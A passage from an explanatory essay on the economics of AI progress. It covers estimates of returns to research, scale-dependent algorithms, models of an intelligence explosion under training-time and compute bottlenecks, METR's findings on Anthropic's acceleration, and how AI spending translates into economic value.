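| Logic puzzles (SAT) | efficiency of solvers | 3.5 |
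| Computer chips | density | about 5 |

In simple models, progress speeds up once AI does the research if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The Stockfish estimate is below 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1. In the other four software fields, the central estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Forethought raises these software estimates by up to a factor of two for improvements after pretraining, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms. It raises them by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. This gives a best guess for r of 1 to 4 for AI software. If computing hardware stopped growing, researchers could not expand their experiments, so Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2. It also expects r to fall towards zero eventually, since there must be some limit to what fixed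 hardware can do.

The adjustments are reasonable judgements rather than measurements. The 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI lies inside the lower range. None of this evidence shows with any confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

### Measuring the efficiency of algorithms

To estimate r for AI, researchers first need to know how fast algorithms have improved. One way to measure this is to choose a performance level and record how much compute models from different years needed to reach it. OpenAI used this method and found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

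Another method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(p×t)

D_eff = D × e^(q×t)

Here t is the time in years, and p and q are the rates at which better algorithms increase the effectiveness of each parameter and each token. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q even if physical compute stays constant. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years.

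Ho and colleagues estimated this halving time at about eight months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. If research input had doubled once a year, that interval alone would allow any r from 0.5 to 6.

Later estimates are no more precise. In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI compared several studies and guessed that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Using tenfold instead of the common earlier estimate of threefold would slightly more than double r.

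The essay also points out that the usual statistical models assume every developer has equally good methods at any given date. This assumption is false, and it can greatly bias the result if developers with more compute also tend to have better methods.

Better data may account for much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. Developers now filter web text carefully and train on text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The reduction looks so large partly because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

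### Why the estimates of r are weak

Even a perfect measure of efficiency would leave r uncertain, because research input has rarely changed independently of everything else. The Jones equation has three constants, so identifying them takes at least four measurements of efficiency. Many are available for Stockfish, but most of the other software fields have only an average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. The same problem makes Wright's law hard to distinguish from Moore's law.

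Researchers are also hard to count. For chess programs, the relevant people might be the few who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrow group usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input lowers the estimate of r. Ideas also come from other fields. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues considered studying the price of light but gave up because they could not add up the research behind electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

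AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and staff and compute have grown together. Suppose that each year a company doubles its staff, triples its compute for experiments and triples its software efficiency. Then r is 1.58 if only staff matter, 1 if only experiments matter, and 1.23 if the two matter equally. The company's record doesn't show which figure is right, and the choice matters a lot for forecasts where one input grows much faster than the other.

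The same ambiguity affects the debate about Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR attributes mostly to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports critics' observation that the company's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so both sides could be right.

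According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Garicano and Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the Jones equation, this means β is above zero, as it is for computer chips. This finding alone does not show that r is below 1.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

A further problem is that the benefit of some algorithms grows with the size of the training run. If developers adopt such an algorithm and then train ever larger models, measured efficiency rises even if researchers discover nothing more.

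*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. It compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and with transformers stripped of improvements made since 2017.

The later improvements helped, but most saved less than half the compute, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure at a small scale was 7.9.

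The gap between LSTMs and transformers widened as the models grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their scaling exponents differ. The loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in C. Removing the later improvements changed the transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089.

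Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the scale of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | × 352 |
| OpenAI's 2020 balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's | × 3.7 |
| Other improvements | × 2.6 |
| Total | × 3,360 |

The gains from the first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they warned that they observed no gain that large in their data and that the benefit of some algorithms depends on scale.

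The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because it comes from extrapolating the measured curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning might also improve the LSTMs. But the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain under these alternatives.

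The choice of baseline can determine the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a fixed design, a transformer that uses only part of its parameters for each token, and assume that developers train it with exponentially growing compute. The design appears to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress. If research input doubled each year, a forecaster would get an r of 0.7 from the first comparison and 0 from the second.

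This is good evidence that estimates covering 2012 to 2023 credit research with gains that came from growing compute. It is much weaker evidence about later progress, because the study stops in 2023 and does not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving during a recent year when training compute grew little. Better data could explain that more easily than compute growth could.

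### Whether frequent measurement removes the bias

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that the bias is small if companies measure progress often. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. It calculates that its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold.

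Part of that gain may come from the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. On these figures, the usual calculation overestimates r by about 30%.

The bias shrinks when the two models are closer in date because compute has less time to grow between them. Suppose a new algorithm's advantage grows as C^0.39, as the transformer's did. If a company compares it with the old algorithm only after compute has grown a thousandfold, the advantage is about 15 times as large as at the start. If compute has grown by only 40%, the advantage is 14% larger. Later comparisons are between models that both use the new algorithm, so they don't include its growing advantage over the old one.

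Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months and concludes that their estimates of r are probably not much too high. The reasoning is sound, but outsiders can't check the guess. The reasoning also doesn't apply to public estimates that compare models over a decade.

Growing compute may also help researchers find new algorithms, an effect that frequent measurement cannot correct for. Forethought points out that each larger scale may have offered easy discoveries that nobody could look for before. If compute stopped growing, such discoveries could run out, and r would then fall even if every past gain had been measured perfectly.

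### Experiments that could measure r

The simplest improvement would be for companies to publish Davidson's comparison, which tests how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's training compute. Combined with records of staff and experiments, these results would give a cleaner estimate of r than any public data.

To separate the effect of researchers from that of compute, a company could randomly give similar teams different compute budgets and measure how much each team improves an algorithm. If teams with four times the compute made progress 60% faster, progress would scale as compute to the power 0.34, with the number of researchers held constant. Varying team size while holding compute constant would measure the effect of labour. Together, these trials would give the equivalent of λ, the exponent on research input, for labour and compute separately.

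Measuring β requires a longer experiment, such as keeping a team and its compute fixed and seeing how quickly its progress slows. In the example with 30% annual growth, after two years efficiency would be growing 21% a year if λ is 1 and β is 0.69, and 25% a year if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.35. Progress usually comes in irregular jumps, as when Stockfish adopted neural networks in 2020, so telling these cases apart would probably take many teams or many years.

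Researchers could measure the role of data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new datasets. If the new data cut the compute needed by the same factor with either algorithm, the gains from data and algorithms would multiply. Otherwise, part of the total gain would come from using the new data and the new algorithm together.

Epoch AI also calls for tests like those of Gundlach and colleagues at much larger scales, and for estimates of progress in the stages after pretraining. Cost is the main obstacle. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older-generation GPUs. Checking whether an algorithm's advantage keeps growing at the largest scales would take training runs that only a few companies can afford.

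## Feedback when AI does the research

Until recently, people did almost all AI research, and their number does not depend on how efficient AI software is. If AI systems did the research instead, more efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would then improve the software further. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and a period in which it keeps accelerating progress is called an intelligence explosion.

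### The threshold at r = 1

The Jones equation shows when the feedback loop from AI doing research would speed up. In this equation, software efficiency A grows at a rate of θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research labour is then proportional to software efficiency, so I = c × A for some constant c.
2. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).
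3. Since r is λ/β, the exponent λ − β equals β × (r − 1).

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(β×(r−1)), so the next doubling takes 2^(β×(1−r)) times as long. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1 and slows down if r is below 1. One doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour, which eventually produces r more doublings.

The table gives the years needed to reach each level if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

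| Doublings of efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| No limit | never | never | 7.7 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. At r = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long, and the twentieth alone takes 14 years.

Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but exaggerates the speed. If r is 1.2, λ must then also be 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. That is unlikely when researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 29 years in total.

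### Where the formula stops applying

In the r = 1.2 column, the fifty-first doubling would take less than nine hours, and efficiency would already be 10^15 times its starting level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes such a curve would reach infinity. Physicists treat an infinite result as a sign that a model breaks down before that point, and Ord recommends reading these models the same way. The formula may still describe a large part of the rise.

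A limit on efficiency must eventually stop the rise, since no algorithm could run an expert mind on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away this limit is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. A human lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 FLOP, so matching that efficiency would require a 10,000-fold gain.

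Human learning is probably not the limit either. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, far fewer than the Chinchilla rule calls for. Correcting this imbalance might by itself improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. After adding guesses for better teaching material and better learning algorithms, Davidson and Houlden put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, or 20 to 53 doublings. They acknowledge that these gains would be much larger than any researchers have documented.

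Progress would slow well before the limit if good ideas ran out gradually. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress starts to slow.

### Training time

Many improvements help with research only after a developer has trained a new model. Ord shows that this delay matters more than the size of each improvement. If each cycle of improvement and training takes at least a month, at most 12 fit in a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains. Capability can become infinite by some date only if the time per cycle shrinks quickly towards zero.

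Suppose that, in the r = 1.2 example, each trip around the feedback loop doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. The doublings speed up for about seven years, then settle at one a month. Growth is exponential from then on, but efficiency still rises 4,096-fold a year.

Ord thinks a pattern like this is plausible, with a slow exponential giving way to a faster one that then levels off. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions and tools. But these cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

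Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden model this by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical case, software efficiency then has to double six times instead of five before the pace doubles, because developers use one doubling to halve training time. The extra doubling barely changes their results.

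A limit on training time therefore rules out the infinite result but still allows very rapid progress. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Work that AI can't yet do

The threshold at r = 1 also assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do some of it, they can become the bottleneck. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work instantaneous, and the rest takes people as long as before. The whole job then goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That limit is 2 times as fast if AI does half the work, 10 times if it does 90% and 100 times if it does 99%.

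Some of the remaining work is very different from programming. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an *Economist* article reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*, gives the example of negotiating to acquire a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Good training data are also harder to generate where a computer can't check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts such fields with mathematics and coding, where AI can write many problems and keep only the examples that pass a check.

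The cap is less strict if researchers can rearrange their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to a comment on a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, if coding had taken half of each researcher's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise suggests either that researchers can replace some other work with code or that much of the extra code is worth little.

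Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as valuable as before and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Incomplete automation also makes it harder to infer r from a speed-up. As AI takes over a larger share of the work, the cap rises, so progress can accelerate for years even if r is below 1. Once automation is complete, progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1.

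### Whether labour can replace experiments

AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, a larger workforce would have less compute per researcher. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L in a standard formula:

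effective research input = (w × K^m + (1 − w) × L^m)^(1/m), where m = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w). The table shows how much effective research input rises as labour grows, with w at 0.5 and compute fixed.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | × 1.8 | × 3.2 | × 4.3 |
| × 900 | × 2.0 | × 30 | × 240 |
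| No limit | × 2 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can at most double the effective input in this example. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

The threshold for an explosion therefore depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before.
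- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With a weight of 0.5, r has to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If companies respond by using a lot more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, which means compute per employee rose about sixfold each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

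Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This version uses the number of such experiments as an input, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. It gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

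The estimates conflict because the price of compute falls in one version and rises in the other. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured per operation, compute got cheaper, so the growing share suggests that it can replace other inputs. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured that way, the growing share suggests that compute is hard to do without.

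Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the result.

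The main disagreement is over how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This implies an exponent of about 0.2 on compute, so a moderate shortage would be manageable. But guesses about a tenfold cut in compute are weak evidence about a workforce 900 times as large, and at that scale the value of σ makes a large difference.

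### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company automates all its AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which gives the figure of 900. They hold compute constant. They set σ to 1 and include the discount for limited compute in r, so the threshold remains at 1.

The simulation draws random values for four inputs from these ranges:

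| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | × 2 | × 8 | × 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the efficiency limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from asking five AI researchers. Their answers were equivalent to a tenfold speed-up of software progress when they were asked directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple formula gives 15-fold. It raises the number of researchers to the power of 0.3 and their thinking speed to the power of 0.5, so having 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace by 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast would multiply it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower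 median estimate, 8-fold, because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

The median r of 1.2 also rests mostly on judgement. It starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Two adjustments raise that to 4, and three more reduce it to 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden measure the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. They assume that software caused half of that progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace. The last column below assumes that the initial speed-up continues, with no feedback and no limit.

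| Result | Simulation | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results, which Davidson and Houlden emphasise, are almost the same without the feedback loop. The loop accelerates progress in some runs, falling returns slow it down in others, and over a whole year these effects nearly cancel. The 57% therefore depends mainly on the range chosen for the initial speed-up. Feedback matters much more for short bursts, where it roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months.

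In another version of the simulation, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before automation is complete. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, largely because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

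The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and accepts that a conceptual breakthrough or better data could change the result.

Naam's central argument is that returns diminish at every step of the loop. Exponents multiply along a chain, so several moderate losses can produce a very weak loop. For example, if the loop had three links with an exponent of 0.5 each, its overall exponent would be 0.125, which would have to be eight times larger to reach 1. But an error in any link's exponent changes the result proportionally, and researchers have hardly measured some of the links.

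Naam also cites the companies' own records. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks, but a chart from the company showed none that AI had completed entirely on its own.

This is good evidence that full automation had not arrived by the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, which depends on r and on the need for compute. Success rates can also change quickly. For example, OpenAI's models doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October.

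In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that large teams of agents solve many problems faster but gain little on harder ones. This means a small λ in the Jones equation, which lowers r if β stays the same. He relies on few experiments and expects to revise the conclusion as more data arrive.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has recently excelled, where great persistence uncovers many overlooked results. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If research follows the same path, current failure rates do not reliably predict those of the next few years. The comparison is strongest for tasks with a clear score, but unlike proofs, many ideas in AI research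 need a training run to test them.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but two months later METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

### Evidence from Anthropic

METR's finding is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 times, and according to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration.

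The measurement could be wrong in either direction. METR warns that the capability index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Automating more research tasks, however, could speed up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

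Employees report much larger gains than the company as a whole has shown. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about 4 times as much. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubts that this is equivalent to everyone doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that by October, users of the best internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence.

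Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals would be consistent with a doubling for the company. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponent of 0.3, 12 times as much research labour multiplies the pace of software progress by 12^0.3, or 2.1. The close match is probably a coincidence, but duplicated work and limited compute could easily account for a gap this large between individual and company gains.

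Tests of particular research skills show where AI is strongest. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable ones. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

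Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step for 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

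None of this evidence shows whether r is above or below 1. People still direct most of the research at Anthropic, so its progress could have doubled in speed because AI took over more of the work, whatever the value of r. To separate that effect from r, outsiders would need to know how much of the work AI does, how much compute goes into experiments, and how fast the models improve. Anthropic withheld much of this information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too.

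## From investment to economic output

Investors want to know how much revenue another dollar of AI spending will bring, and governments want to know how much it will add to national income. Both forecasts join three links: money buys compute, compute produces capability, and capability produces economic value. If every link is a power law, the exponents multiply:

value = constant × spending^(b₁ × b₂ × b₃)

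The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that b₁ is 0.9, because large orders drive up the price of chips, and that the time horizon grows as compute to the power b₂ = 0.5. Only b₃, the exponent from the horizon to value, varies.

| b₃ | Overall exponent | Value after spending doubles | Value after spending rises tenfold | Spending needed to double value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | × 1.28 | × 2.3 | × 6.9 |
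| 0.2 | 0.09 | × 1.06 | × 1.2 | × 2,200 |
| 2 | 0.90 | × 1.87 | × 7.9 | × 2.2 |

If b₃ is 0.2, a developer who raised b₂ from 0.5 to 1 would still need to spend 47 times as much to double value. If any exponent is zero, more spending does not increase value, however high the other exponents are.

Cheaper compute changes the constant but not the exponents. In the first row, doubling the compute each dollar buys would raise value by 32% with no extra spending. Lu points out that if efficiency keeps doubling, the supply of compute grows exponentially even on a constant yearly budget.

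### Altman's claim about value

In *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. He concluded that there was no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

If intelligence I rises by one point each time resources R double, and each point multiplies value by 2^s, then value scales as R^s, by the same substitution that turned the capability index into a time horizon. Value per dollar scales as R^(s−1), which falls as R grows if s is below 1, so even exponentially growing value can be a poor return.

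If value grows faster than exponentially, s rises with I. Value per dollar must then rise eventually, but perhaps only after enormous spending. Suppose value is 2^(0.02 × I²). After ten doublings of resources, value has quadrupled while cost has risen 1,024-fold, so value per dollar is 1/256 of its starting level. It keeps falling until the 25th doubling and returns to its starting level only at the 50th. Altman's conclusion therefore needs the stronger premise that s is already about 1 or more.

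Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources has some support, since test scores often rise by a roughly fixed amount per doubling of compute. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so a forecaster can choose a scale that makes the relation logarithmic. Only the combined relation between resources and value can be tested, and Altman's essay gives no data on value.

Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, while annual recurring revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. A 10-fold rise in revenue on a 9.5-fold rise in capacity implies a power-law exponent of 1.02.

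Gigawatts measure electrical power, however, and newer chips do more computing per watt. If efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, the rate Heffernan cites for AI supercomputers, then compute grew 17-fold and the exponent falls to 0.81. OpenAI also uses much of its capacity to serve customers. Twice as many customers need about twice the compute and pay about twice as much, so the exponent could be near 1 even if the models never improved. These figures are good evidence that OpenAI could sell the capacity it built, but weak evidence of how much greater intelligence is worth.

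### What a better model adds to a worker's output

Giving similar workers different models is a more direct test. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) did this with 300 professional translators, who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali randomly assigned each translator one of 13 language models or no AI, and paid a bonus for translations that experienced professionals graded highly. For a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) ran a similar experiment on consultants, data analysts and managers.

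| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | over 500 |
| Typical task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Change in time per tenfold increase in compute | −12.3% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Change in quality per tenfold increase in compute | +0.18 standard deviations | none detected |

Translators' earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose 16.1% with each tenfold increase in training compute. This corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.065. At that rate, doubling compute would raise earnings by 4.6%, and it would take about 44,000 times the compute to double them.

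The models in the translation study spanned only a little more than a hundredfold range of compute, so that last figure is a long extrapolation. The linear trend in time also cannot continue indefinitely. Tasks took 414 seconds on average with AI, and the fitted time falls by about 51 seconds per tenfold increase in compute, so it would reach zero after about eight more tenfold increases. Most of the gain went to slower translators, whose time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for faster ones.

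In the 2025 experiment, having any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, but the effect of compute was uncertain. If compute had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least as large as the one observed about 31% of the time. Each year of progress in models cut task time by a statistically significant 8%. Merali attributes 56% of this to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the split depends on the uncertain estimate of compute's effect.

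When models worked alone on analysis and writing tasks, each tenfold increase in compute raised the quality of their work by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, and the best models averaged above 6. But people using the models scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the work of weak models and made the work of strong ones worse. The way people used the models therefore kept the exponent from capability to value close to zero for quality.

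A company could avoid that loss by letting a strong model work alone. The participants also used a plain chat window with little access to tools, and the tasks took about an hour at most. The experiments therefore give a reasonable estimate for chatbots assisting people in 2024 and 2025, but a weak one for agents that now complete long projects.

### Why gains on tasks do not add up

Suppose each unit of a firm's output takes an hour of writing and an hour of site visits, and AI makes the writing k times as fast. A unit then takes 1 + 1/k hours instead of 2, which multiplies output per hour by 2/(1 + 1/k). The exponent in the last column is the percentage gain in output from making the writing another 1% faster.

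| Speed of writing (k) | Output | Exponent at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | × 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | × 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 100 | × 1.98 | 0.01 |
| No limit | × 2 | 0 |

If writing takes half of a worker's time and AI speeds up only the writing, output can at most double. The exponent relating output to writing speed equals the share of working time still spent on writing, so it shrinks as AI improves. A forecaster who measured an exponent of 0.5 at the start and assumed it stayed constant would expect a hundredfold speed-up in writing to raise output tenfold, but output would not quite double.

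Even the doubling requires the writers to spend their freed time on site visits. If they can't do that work, the firm produces no more than before, although it could employ fewer writers.

The same limit applies to estimates for a whole economy. Merali's two papers predict that AI will raise US productivity over a decade, one by 6.9% and the other, from 2025, by about 20%. Both use a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and by the saving on each task. The 2025 paper uses a productivity gain of 175% as the saving. But a saving can't exceed 100% of a cost, and a 175% productivity gain saves 64% of the labour on a task.

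Using 64% in the formula and keeping the mix of tasks unchanged lowers the predicted gain from 20% to about 8%. Even if every affected task were completed instantly, the gain would be only 13%. It could be larger if AI spread to more tasks or if the economy shifted towards the work AI makes cheap. Merali also leaves out faster scientific progress and regards the 20% as a possible lower bound.

### Growth models with bottlenecks

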